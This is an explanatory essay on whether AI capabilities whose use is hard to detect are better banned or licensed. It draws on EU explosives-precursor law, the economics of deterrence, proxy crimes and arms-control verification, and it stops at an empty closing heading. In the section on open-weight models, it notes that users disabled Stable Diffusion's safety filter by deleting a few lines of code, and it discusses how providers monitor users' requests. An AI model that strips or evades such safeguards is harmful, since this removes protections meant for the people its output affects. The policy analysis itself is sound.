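# Banning or licensing AI capabilities when their use is hard to detect

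## Bans, licences and uses that nobody can observe

Governments usually restrict dangerous technologies by banning or licensing them. They have done both with explosives, poisons and weapons, and since 2023 politicians, researchers and companies have proposed both for artificial intelligence. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, lists proposals to stop the development of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), to ban or restrict openly available models above a certain capacity, and to require operators of large language models to hold a licence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for licensing in testimony to the US Senate.

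Bans and licences are both easiest to enforce when someone can detect violations. Regulators can reasonably hope to do this with a chemical plant, which needs a building, a workforce and deliveries. Software violations are often harder to detect, because a program can run on a machine in a locked room and its output may never leave that room. To decide how much this should affect a lawmaker's choice between a ban and a licence, we first need to define "licence" and especially "detect", because people use both words to mean several different things.

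### Ban, licence and registration

A ban forbids an activity to everyone it covers and offers no permits. A licence is permission to do something otherwise forbidden, on conditions such as keeping records, accepting inspection and losing the permission for misconduct. Registration requires people to tell the government who they are and what they are doing, usually before they start, but they don't have to wait for approval. Guha and colleagues distinguish licensing from registration by the work the government does beforehand. A licensing authority reviews and deliberates, while registration is closer to a formality. Official labels are often unreliable. The United States "registers" pesticides after a detailed cost-benefit analysis, so that registration is in practice a licence. Similarly, a licence on terms that hardly anyone can meet is in practice a ban.

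*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) places permitting rules on a spectrum from exemption (no permit needed) to prohibition (no permit allowed). General permits and specific permits fall in between. A general permit lets anyone go ahead unless the agency withdraws its approval, while a specific permit requires the agency's approval first. An agency that issues specific permits learns who is carrying on the activity, where, and which standards they have to meet. If it instead issues a general permit with no duty to report, it doesn't know who is carrying on the activity or whom to investigate. How much an agency learns from licensing therefore depends on the application form and the reporting duties.

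The European Union has tried bans, licences and registration for the same chemicals, such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which have ordinary uses but are also ingredients of homemade bombs. A law that took effect in September 2014 banned the general public from acquiring, importing, possessing or using these chemicals above set concentrations, but let each member state choose licences or registration instead. By January 2017, 12 states had kept the ban and 16 had licensing, registration or some mixture, according to the European Commission's *Application of, and delegation of power under, Regulation 98/2013* (2017).

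The main benefit to the licensing states was knowledge. The Commission reported that their authorities better understood which private individuals held the substances and why they wanted them. Under the current version of the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), this knowledge comes from licence applications and sales records. The authority considers the applicant's need, whether a weaker or different substance would do, any criminal record, and the plans for storage. A licence lasts three years at most, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. At each sale the shop checks the buyer's identity and licence, writes the amount on the licence, and keeps the details for 18 months in case inspectors ask for them.

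Under a flat ban, the authority receives no licence applications and so has no files. The advantage of a flat ban is that any private person who has the chemical is breaking the law, so nobody has to check whether a particular bottle is permitted. Exemptions weaken that advantage. The EU ban exempts people who need the chemicals for their trade, and the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) found that some of the people who prepared recent attacks had bought their chemicals by falsely claiming professional use.

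Licensing files also cover only people who applied. In some licensing states, applications fell well below their first-year level, which the European Commission took as a sign that members of the public had switched to harmless substitutes. That may be right, but applications would also fall if people were buying online or across a border without a licence, and the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) mentions reports of criminals trying to do so.

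Registration was the least effective option. Under the old law, as summarised in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2013/98*, each seller kept its own register of transactions. People planning attacks, especially suicide attackers, were willing to give their real names, and a register gave no warning unless the police received it in time. After attacks, investigators reportedly found in many cases that the attackers were already on the registers of several shops. The 2019 law keeps the ban and the optional licence but drops the registration option.

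The same law ended licensing for four chemicals, including potassium chlorate, on the ground that private individuals had no legitimate use for them. The choice between a ban and a licence therefore depended on legitimate need. The law's listed criteria are the level of threat, the volume of trade, and whether a weaker concentration would be enough, and they do not include the chance of catching a secret user.

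### Five points at which a rule can apply

A lawmaker can regulate a technology's development, sale, possession or use, or the open display of the result. Different people can observe each of these.

Developing an AI capability involves colleagues, suppliers and money, all of which outsiders can observe. Training a large AI model, for instance, takes specialised computing hardware. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that the companies that sell or rent this hardware probably already check their customers against US trade blacklists.

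A sale involves at least two parties, and if customers can find the seller, inspectors usually can too. Sellers can also report suspicious customers. EU law requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases of bomb ingredients within 24 hours, and in 2015 a shop's report helped German police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. But small parcels are much harder for customs officers to intercept than bulk goods, and a download involves no parcel.

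A search can more or less settle whether someone has a drum of chemicals, but it is less conclusive for a computer file. Finding a copy proves possession, but failing to find one proves very little, which leaves the possessor as the only reliable source. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines orders that tell a firm to destroy an AI model and finds that they depend on the firm's own sworn certificate. Outsiders can't readily confirm the deletion, because the files are quick to copy and further training may make a derivative hard to recognise.

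The person who uses a tool knows that it has been used, but the victim may not. If the tool runs on somebody else's computers, the operator of those computers may also know, and much of what follows about AI depends on that possibility.

Some users have to display their results openly. Prosecutors who want a conviction must put their evidence before a court, and a company must show its product to buyers. An intelligence service that only wants to know something never has to display anything. Rules that apply at this stage are easy to enforce, because anyone can see the display, but they come late. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the AI rules of places that host no leading AI developer. Schwab and colleagues write that "enforcement waits on harm" there, because prohibitions address what somebody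 does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

When an activity is hard to observe, lawmakers often use a proxy rule, which regulates something visible instead. The EU's chemicals law, for example, is meant to prevent bomb-making, but that happens in private, so the law covers the purchase of the chemicals. The burden of a proxy rule falls largely on people who were never going to hurt anyone. Anderljung and Hazell use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for this problem, in which restricting a capability can reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse. They would still accept such restrictions where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and there is a reasonably targeted way to impose them.

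### Noticing, tracing and proving

"Detecting" a violation can mean noticing it, tracing it or proving it. Noticing means becoming aware that the forbidden act has happened or is about to. Tracing means connecting the act to a particular person or organisation. Proving means showing, to the standard a court or regulator requires, that that person or organisation did it and that the law forbade it.

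Authorities can trace the people behind an attack and still fail to notice the plot beforehand. A bombing is obvious once it happens, and the sellers' registers then helped investigators trace the buyers of the ingredients, but the registers did almost nothing to help anyone notice the plot in advance. By contrast, someone at the Frankfurt shop noticed something odd before any harm had occurred.

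Intent is hard to prove when an act has innocent explanations. Someone with a shed full of peroxide may say it is for cleaning, and a prosecutor who has to prove they intended to build a bomb may lose. If possession is itself an offence, the prosecutor no longer has to prove intent. Biber and Ruhl describe a broader version of this tactic, in which an agency issues no permits at all for some common activity and then declines to prosecute most of the people who engage in it. The agency can then use small, frequent violations, which are easy to prove, to prosecute people whose serious violations are hard to prove. However, nobody covered by the rule can tell whether the agency will prosecute them.

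The probability that a violation is penalised is the product of the probabilities of the three steps. If somebody notices half of all violations, investigators trace a fifth of those, and prosecutors prove half of the traced cases, then one violation in twenty ends in a penalty. Economists base their account of deterrence on this figure, called the detection probability and usually written *p*.

Even this assumes that the authorities punish every violation they can prove, which is a little generous. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. Each entry names the sponsor, so a missing result is easy to see and to trace. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of a sample of trials were in breach, and officials had avoided punishing anyone, although the possible fines ran to thousands of dollars a day. So *p* can be close to zero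 even when violations are easy to see, and a regulator who blames poor enforcement on invisible violations may have some other problem.

### Seeing the tool and seeing the purpose

An observer may be able to see that somebody is using a tool but not what they are using it for.

Encryption, the scrambling of data so that only the intended recipient can read it, is the standard example. An internet provider can usually tell that a customer's connection is encrypted, when it is active, how much data passes and roughly where the data goes. The provider can't read the content, so messages planning a crime look much like a bank transfer. A ban on all encryption would therefore be fairly easy to enforce, except against people who disguise their traffic, but it would also outlaw online banking. A ban on encryption for criminal purposes would not harm honest users, but it couldn't be enforced by watching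 the traffic. Encryption has low distinguishability, the term arms-control scholars use for how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one.

Commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for secretly taking over a person's phone or computer, is hard to notice, whereas anyone can notice encryption but its purpose is hard to prove. The more advanced spyware works without any mistake by the victim, even a click on a bad link, and leaves traces that only a specialist is likely to find. Those traces leave little doubt about what the software was doing, but they may not show which government installed it or whether a judge had approved the surveillance. Tracing spyware is therefore almost as hard as noticing it.

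### Hosted and open-weight models

AI can resemble either case, depending mainly on whose computer the model runs on.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can see those requests unless it has arranged not to. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), this allows the provider to check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its terms of use. But the provider may still not know what a request is for. A request to find the security holes in a piece of software may come from an attacker or from the engineer whose job is to patch them.

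The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights, the numbers that determine how it generates its output, are freely available for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines without the developer seeing anything. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or pass on the downloaded model, and no way to retract it. Developers can still look for indirect signs, for example by watching what people try to do with comparable hosted models, but these don't fully make up for the lack of direct observation. Developers also can't rely on safeguards built into the download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can remove them much more easily than they can from a closed model. According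 to Anderljung and Hazell, users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

Much of the policy argument concerns frontier capabilities, meaning abilities found only in the most advanced models at a given time. These abilities change as the technology advances, and lawmakers have mostly used proxies to define them. California's 2025 law, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This threshold applies to a model's development, which outsiders could check, and does not cover how anyone later uses the model.

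Suppose a legislature forbids a particular use of a model that people can run at home. Nobody else sees the use, the user can deny having the model file, and the result may never appear in public. A licensing law would give the authority a record of everyone who applied. But the authority would know no more about people who did not apply than it would under a ban, since a licensing law is a ban for anyone without a licence. If nobody can see the use, does a ban have any effect, and is a licence any better?

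## What the chance of being caught does to a ban and to a licence

A ban on a use that nobody can see may still have some effect, but very little of it will come from the threat of punishment. Economists work out how much that threat deters people with a simple model. Its modern form comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and money. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

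### The deterrence condition

Let *g* be what a violator gains compared with the best lawful alternative, *F* the penalty in money terms, and *p* the probability of detection. Someone who regards a 2% chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 20 will comply if *pF* is greater than *g*. People who dislike risk will comply at a somewhat lower *pF*, and people who enjoy it will need a somewhat higher one.

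People also obey laws for reasons that have nothing to do with punishment. Becker put these into a catch-all variable that includes a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act". Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, distinguish the guilt that people feel when they break a moral rule from the disapproval they meet if others see them do it. If *N* stands for all such moral and social costs, a ban deters a use when

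*pF* + *N* > *g*

This version of the condition only sets out the quantities that a lawmaker could try to change. Working out how large *N* is for an actual ban requires evidence about behaviour.

The gain from forbidden use also has two parts, one that can be kept secret and one that depends on using the results openly. A company that secretly reads a competitor's messages can profit from them without telling anyone. But police officers who read a suspect's messages may want to show them to a court, and a firm that makes a product with a forbidden tool has to sell the product. Other people can sometimes take away the open part without punishing anyone. A court can refuse the evidence, and customers can refuse the product if they know how the firm made it.

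If a user would gain 100 from a forbidden use, 60 of it in secret and 40 through open display, a penalty of 1,000 with a 2% chance of detection won't deter them, because the expected penalty is only 20. Punishment alone would deter this user only if the penalty exceeded 5,000. Removing the gain from open display would still leave a secret gain of 60 against an expected penalty of 20. Adding moral and social pressure equivalent to a loss of 45 would raise the total expected loss to 65, still less than the full gain of 100. Doing both would deter the user, because the expected loss of 65 would exceed the remaining gain of 60.

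That margin is thin, and it depends on how much of *N* is guilt and how much is disapproval. A user can feel guilty even if nobody else finds out, but disapproval requires exposure, and Polinsky and Shavell note that other people may seldom spot the offender. Suppose that 25 of the 45 comes from disapproval. With a 2% chance of exposure, the expected value of that part is only 0.5, so the total cost falls to 40.5 and the user goes ahead. A lawmaker can therefore rely more on guilt than on reputation to deter secret use.

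### What a licensee has to lose

Licensing can raise *p*, because inspectors know where to find a licensee, and it gives the licensee something to lose besides the fine. Suppose the user in the example holds a licence worth 900 in future lawful business, and audits create a 10% chance of a penalty. The expected cost of a violation is then 10% of 1,900 (the fine of 1,000 plus the value of the licence), or 190. This is more than the gain of 100, so the licensee complies. At 5% the expected cost is only 95, and the licence no longer deters the violation. The break-even point is about 5.3%.

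These percentages are chances of being penalised, not of being audited. If inspectors audit a tenth of licensees each year but recognise the violation only half the time, *p* is 5% and the licence fails. Frequent audits therefore help little if a violation leaves no evidence.

The licence also has to be worth keeping. A licensee with nothing to lose except the fine would face an expected fine of 100 at the higher audit rate, which only equals the gain. Under a ban there is no licence to withdraw, so only the fine and moral reluctance can deter use.

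Licensing mainly deters people who have lawful business to protect. A secret user who never applied for a licence still faces a 2% chance of losing 1,000, an expected penalty of 20, just as under the ban. Anyone who wants only the forbidden use also has a good reason not to apply, since applying would raise the expected loss from 20 to 190.

Withdrawing a licence can prevent harm directly as well as deter it. Polinsky and Shavell treat the loss of a driving licence, or of the right to operate in a market, as similar to imprisonment but milder, because it removes people from a position in which they can do harm. An authority could do this to a customer of a hosted model by having the provider close the account. Withdrawing a licence would be much less effective against someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because they would still have the model.

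Licensing also makes it easier to get violators to confess. An authority can encourage them to report themselves by charging slightly less than their expected penalty. According to Polinsky and Shavell, self-reporting saves the authority the cost of finding violators and may allow someone to limit the harm. A licensee with an expected cost of 190 might confess in return for a charge of 180 and no loss of the licence. An unlicensed user with an expected penalty of 20 would pay no more than 20, so the authority would have to offer something close to an amnesty.

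### Why a flag is not proof

The provider of a hosted model can try to raise *p* by running an automatic detector over its users' requests, but most of the users it flags may be innocent. Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 users (2%) are breaking the rules, and the detector flags 90% of violators and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 18 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 innocent users, so only 18 of the 67 flagged users, or about 27%, are guilty.

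Innocent users outnumber violators by 49 to one, so a detector that catches most violators and wrongly flags only 5% of innocent users still flags more innocent users than violators. This surprises many people, because a detector with these error rates sounds accurate. For 95% of the flagged users to be guilty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A second detector would help if its errors were independent of the first one's, but both may well flag the same innocent requests.

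Suppose the authority punished everyone who was flagged anyway. A violator would expect to lose 900 and an innocent user 50, so breaking the rules would add 850 to a user's expected losses. Polinsky and Shavell explain that this difference is the source of deterrence, so mistaken convictions weaken deterrence just as mistaken acquittals do. Here, 850 is still far more than the gain of 100, so the policy would deter very well. But it would fine 49 innocent people 1,000 each and drive away anyone whose lawful use of the model was worth less than 50 to them.

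A flag is better used as a reason to investigate. It narrows the search from 1,000 people to 67 and misses only two violators. But investigators then need other evidence of what each user was doing. If an attacker's requests look just like a software engineer's, the detector has made violations easier to notice but no easier to prove, and *p* remains low.

### Raising the penalty instead

If *p* is stuck at 2%, a lawmaker may want to raise *F*. Becker's theory gives some support for this. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged and saves money on police and courts. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy combines a near-zero chance of conviction with an enormous penalty.

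Polinsky and Shavell give the standard formula for a fixed *p*, which is a fine equal to the harm divided by *p*. If a use causes harm of 300 and *p* is 2%, the fine should be 15,000. This fine makes violators pay for the harm on average, and lets them go ahead if they gain more than the harm. But a ban is meant to stop them all, so its penalty has to exceed the largest gain divided by *p*.

Several things limit the use of very large penalties. Someone who owns 3,000 can't pay a fine of 5,000, so raising the fine to five million wouldn't deter them any more. Prison can add to the threat, but it is expensive for everybody. If every violation carries the maximum penalty, someone who has already committed a small one faces no extra penalty for committing a large one. Polinsky and Shavell add that people may think it unfair to punish a minor act very severely, or to punish an unlucky few when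 most violators escape. Larger penalties also do more harm to people convicted by mistake.

People also seem to respond to severity less than the formula implies. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013, and *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later restatement, *Deterrence*, describes some of the studies behind this. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People with two strikes were arrested about 20% less often than similar people with one, but imprisoning third-time offenders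 for 25 years or more probably cost far more than the benefit was worth.

Changes in policing had more consistent effects. When terrorism alerts brought extra police to the centre of Washington, crime there fell. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, researchers roughly doubled patrols at the places with the most crime, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

Nagin's conclusion about certainty is narrower than the usual slogan, because almost all the evidence concerns the chance of arrest rather than the chance of conviction after an arrest. Becker's theory implies that offenders who respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity must enjoy risk. Nagin's alternative explanation is that people who are arrested can lose their friends' respect and their standing at work, whatever sentence follows. This seems more plausible than an enjoyment of risk when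 the offender is a company or a professional.

It is less clear how far these results apply to secret uses of software. Most of the studies are about street crime, which police can prevent just by being visible. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but crimes like fraud were less affected. Secret use of a forbidden program is more like fraud. The evidence is therefore a good reason not to rely on heavy penalties when convictions are rare, but a weaker reason to expect a modest rise in *p* to change much.

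People can respond only to the chance of being caught that they believe in, so an authority might keep its detection rate secret in the hope that they will overestimate it. In the earlier example, a user who thought that *p* was 12% would hold back even if it was really 2%. But one study Nagin reviews found that young men's estimates of their chance of jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points when they became legal adults, with no convincing change in their behaviour.

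### Acting before or after the harm

A lawmaker who can't set a penalty high enough to deter an act may be able to intervene at a different time. The state can prevent the act, punish it whether or not it does any damage, or wait and punish the damage. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies legal methods partly by when they apply, and *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) works through the choice in more detail.

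Punishing the act rather than the harm has an advantage when offenders have little money. Shavell imagines an act that benefits the offender by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state punishes only the harm, the offender needs assets of at least 500 to be deterred, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the state instead always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act, assets of 50 are enough.

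If the state detects and proves only 2% of the acts, an offender must have assets of 2,500 for the expected penalty to equal the benefit. Punishing the harm instead of the act is then the better method, provided that the harm is visible and investigators can trace it to whoever caused it. This method is unsuitable when victims never learn what happened, and it works poorly for disasters, because no offender could pay for the damage.

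In such cases Shavell favours prevention. If polluters of a reservoir are hard to catch, it may be best to fence it off, which is also cheaper than posting guards. Refusing permission to run a nuclear power plant is also prevention. A licence works in this way when the holder needs something that the authority or a supplier can withhold. It does much less to prevent something that anyone can already do at home, because people can go ahead without the licence.

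The main argument against acting early is that the state may know too little. Officials who don't know which gun owners will threaten someone might do better to punish threats than to stop everyone from carrying a gun. Regulators partly avoid this problem by choosing requirements that are clearly worthwhile and easy to check. Shavell observes that fire inspectors can see whether a hotel has sprinklers, but would need continuous monitoring to know whether people use barbecue grills safely.

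### Crude rules that are cheap to enforce

A lawmaker who wants to preserve valuable uses will usually prefer a tax or a licence with detailed conditions to a flat ban. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, explain why governments may still do better with a ban. One of their examples is Sunday alcohol sales. If the government taxes these sales more heavily, shops can record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector has to check the accounts to find out. If the government bans them, the inspector only has to drive past, and any neighbour can report an open shop.

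In the model, an enforcer receives a reward for each conviction, such as a better career. Proving a violation in court has a cost under either rule, but finding one has a cost only under the tax. Suppose the reward is 10, proof costs 4 and finding an unpaid tax costs another 8. The enforcer will pursue people who break the ban, because that costs only 4, but will ignore tax evaders, because pursuing them would cost 12. The ban shuts down some businesses that do more good than harm, but it may still be better than a tax that nobody enforces. If the reward were 15, the enforcer would pursue tax evaders too, and the tax would be the better rule.

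This is a good argument for bans on things people do in the open. A licence with detailed conditions resembles the tax, since outsiders may be unable to tell whether a licensee is following them. But Glaeser and Shleifer assume that violations of the ban cost essentially nothing to find. That assumption fails for private use, so the ban loses the advantage that justified its crudeness. A ban on selling software may therefore be easier to enforce than a licence to sell it for approved purposes, while a ban on using it in private may be no easier to enforce than the licence.

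A rule that is easy to enforce can also fail to achieve its purpose. Bernheim, Meer and Novarro (2012), in *Do Consumers Exploit Precommitment Opportunities?*, studied US states that allowed longer Sunday hours for alcohol sales. People drank more when bars and restaurants could serve for longer, but not when shops could sell for longer, probably because people can buy alcohol on Saturday and keep it. If the limits on shop hours were meant to reduce drinking, they failed, although they were easy to enforce. Software is even easier to keep, so a ban on sales will do little about copies that people already have.

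### Arguments for and against proxy rules

The alcohol laws show that people may satisfy a proxy rule without changing the behaviour behind it, which is the main risk of such rules. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) examines the criminal version, in which the law punishes conduct that is harmless in itself in order to reduce some other harm. Its standard example is the ban on possessing burglary tools. Another is the ban on carrying more than $10,000 across the US border without reporting it, which makes money laundering harder. A third is the ban on public officials accepting gifts, which is roughly a ban on bribery that doesn't require proof that the official did anything in return. California's computing threshold for frontier models rests on similar reasoning.

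Proxy rules can work in several ways. The reporting rule for cash makes crime less profitable, which lowers *g*. The offence of accepting gifts is easier to prove than bribery, which raises *p*. Police who find burglary tools can stop a burglary before it happens, even if nothing would have deterred the burglar.

Against these benefits, Bystranowski and Mungan set the cost of enforcement and the loss to people who had innocent reasons for the forbidden conduct. In simplified form, a proxy rule is worthwhile when

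*v*[*H*<sub>0</sub> − (1 − *q*)*H*<sub>1</sub>] > (1 − *v*)*B* + *C*

Here *v* is the share of people who would do harm. *H*<sub>0</sub> is the average harm each of them would do without the rule, and *H*<sub>1</sub> is the harm they would still attempt with it. The police stop a share *q* of those attempts in time. *B* is what each innocent person loses because of the rule, and *C* is the cost of enforcement per person.

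Suppose again that 2% of people are violators, that each would do harm of 1,000, and that the rule deters half of them. The benefit per person is 10, so even if enforcement costs nothing, the rule is worthwhile only if the burden on each innocent person is less than about 10. If each violator would do harm of a million, the limit rises to about 10,000. A proxy rule that would be far too burdensome for petty fraud may therefore be reasonable for a weapon that could kill thousands. But the lawmaker has to estimate the harm and the share of violators, and may have little basis for either figure.

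Many legal scholars object to proxy crimes whatever the balance of harms and benefits. Michael Moore, whom Bystranowski and Mungan cite, regards them as a way to evade the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. They can lead to the conviction of people who intended no harm, and the public can't learn from a conviction for possessing a tool what the person really did wrong.

US courts have sometimes agreed. In a 1956 case, police had found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars and some knotted rope in a man's car. The law allowed his conviction unless he could satisfactorily explain why he had them. An appeals court struck the law down because such tools have many lawful uses, but suggested that a presumption of guilt might be acceptable for things people generally hold for illicit purposes, such as opium. By that test, a presumption of guilt would be much harder to justify for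 a general-purpose AI model than for a program built only to break into phones.

Bystranowski and Mungan's remedy is to let defendants escape conviction by showing an innocent purpose. The legislature can decide how strong their evidence must be. A low standard protects more innocent people but also lets more guilty people go free. This remedy would work well for a locksmith, who can point to customers and invoices, but less well for someone who used an AI model alone at home and kept no records, or whose records contain other people's secrets. A licence can solve part of this problem, because it can specify which records to keep and it gives people permission before they risk prosecution.

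Very heavy penalties for the proxy can also backfire. As Bystranowski and Mungan point out, offenders may give up the proxy conduct and commit the main offence anyway. A burglar, for example, can leave the crowbar at home and look for an open window. Someone who wants a forbidden AI capability may likewise avoid the penalty for using a larger model by finding a smaller one that falls outside the rule.

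## How states have chosen what to ban by what they could verify

Usually no court can punish a government for cheating on an arms-control treaty, so the other side's main protection is to notice the cheating early enough to respond. Negotiators have therefore spent decades arguing about what they could detect, and have sometimes banned only that. The clearest example is the treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

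### The 1963 test ban

The three governments had set out to ban every kind of test. In 1958 scientists from several countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor such a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). But seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

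By early 1963 Moscow was offering two or three inspections a year, and in April Washington and London asked for seven. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records Foster's view that other information might rule out as many as half of them, leaving about 25.

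If inspectors had chosen among 25 tremors at random, they would have had a 28% chance of visiting the site of a single secret test with the seven inspections in the American quota, and a 12% chance with the three in the Soviet offer. If five of the 25 tremors had been secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would have been about 84% with seven inspections and 50% with three. Even the Soviet offer would therefore have put a series of tests at serious risk of exposure, although a visit might not have produced proof.

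The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and automatic seismic stations. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The American and British negotiators replied that they would accept a ban without inspections in the other three environments. According to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), the agency proposed a ban in 1965 on underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.5. It explained that this followed the 1963 treaty's approach of banning every test that the United States could detect by itself.

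States also had reasons other than detectability for drawing the line there. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people around the world, so the tests that were easiest to detect were also the most harmful to bystanders. Concern about fallout alone might have led to much the same treaty. President Kennedy also hoped the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and isolate China, which was working on its first bomb.

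The three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere but continued underground. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers to develop weapons, because it made underground testing routine. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), State Department officials pointed to Soviet "technical violations", but the two superpowers had an informal understanding not to criticize each other publicly over breaches.

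### Telling a weapon from its civilian relatives

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe offer a general theory of when verification problems prevent a treaty. Almost every military technology overlaps with civilian technology, and they argue that the prospects for arms control depend on two features of this overlap, distinguishability and integration.

Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge how easily a weapon can be distinguished from similar civilian technology. The first is physical differences, such as the heavy guns and armour that a battleship has and a merchant ship lacks. The others are whether the military version must be produced differently, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version into a weapon. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish by any of these criteria, since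 the same plant can make material for a power station or a bomb. Governments that want to limit such a technology need very good intelligence or intrusive inspections.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, which depends partly on its cost. Integration determines how much unrelated secret information an inspection would expose. Inspectors of a nuclear power programme learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors of a drone factory may learn about many other military and commercial products.

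Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They traced the history of each, scored it high or low on both features, and searched the record for treaties, failed negotiations and the reasons governments gave. Some technologies changed category over time, so they counted 29 cases.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
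|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, long-range missiles after 1970 and early satellites. Governments reached agreements on both. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and later satellites. One agreement, on biological weapons. |

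Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that governments can't monitor without close inspections, but won't let others inspect closely because the inspectors would see too many other secrets. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise an armed satellite. Satellites moved into the dead zone during the 1970s, as newer spacecraft became able to dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses came to rely on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

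Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but the technology has fewer uses. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons may not acquire them, but may make nuclear fuel if they let international inspectors check what they do with it. The treaty therefore bans the weapon and comes close to licensing the materials for it. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments accepted the inspections because inspectors would learn little about anything besides a country's nuclear activities.

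Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, where they suggest rules on behaviour rather than possession. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep them. Other governments could see a violation on the battlefield without inspecting laboratories, though only after the weapons had been used.

### How much the pattern proves

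The scoring depends heavily on judgement, as chemicals and modern biotechnology show. They receive identical scores because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet Vaynman and Volpe place only biotechnology in the dead zone. They decided by examining whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more when governments discussed a treaty. By the 1990s the chemical industry was mature and heavily regulated, with few valuable secrets, and it accepted inspections. Biotechnology companies had many more secrets to protect and fought inspections. This explanation is sensible but circular, because the classification it uses to explain the negotiations was itself based on them.

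Vaynman and Volpe count biotechnology as widely used from 1953, but by their own account its uses multiplied only after 1973, when scientists learned to modify living organisms genetically. Governments had finished negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention by then, so fear of losing industrial secrets may have influenced them less than the classification implies.

It is also hard to separate the effect of technology from other causes with only 29 cases, just two of them in the most favourable category. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on missiles, but by 1972 they had agreed to limit them. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this happened because military missiles and space rockets had come to look different and use different launch sites. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the change to better satellite surveillance. Both explanations could be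 partly right, and the superpowers had also reached rough nuclear parity by then.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that power and politics also matter, and claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, other things being equal. They left out technologies such as semiconductors, which would have fitted the theory but which governments had little reason to limit. The evidence supports their claim reasonably well, but it isn't strong enough for a lawmaker to use the table to predict what will happen to a particular ban.

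### What an inspection gives away

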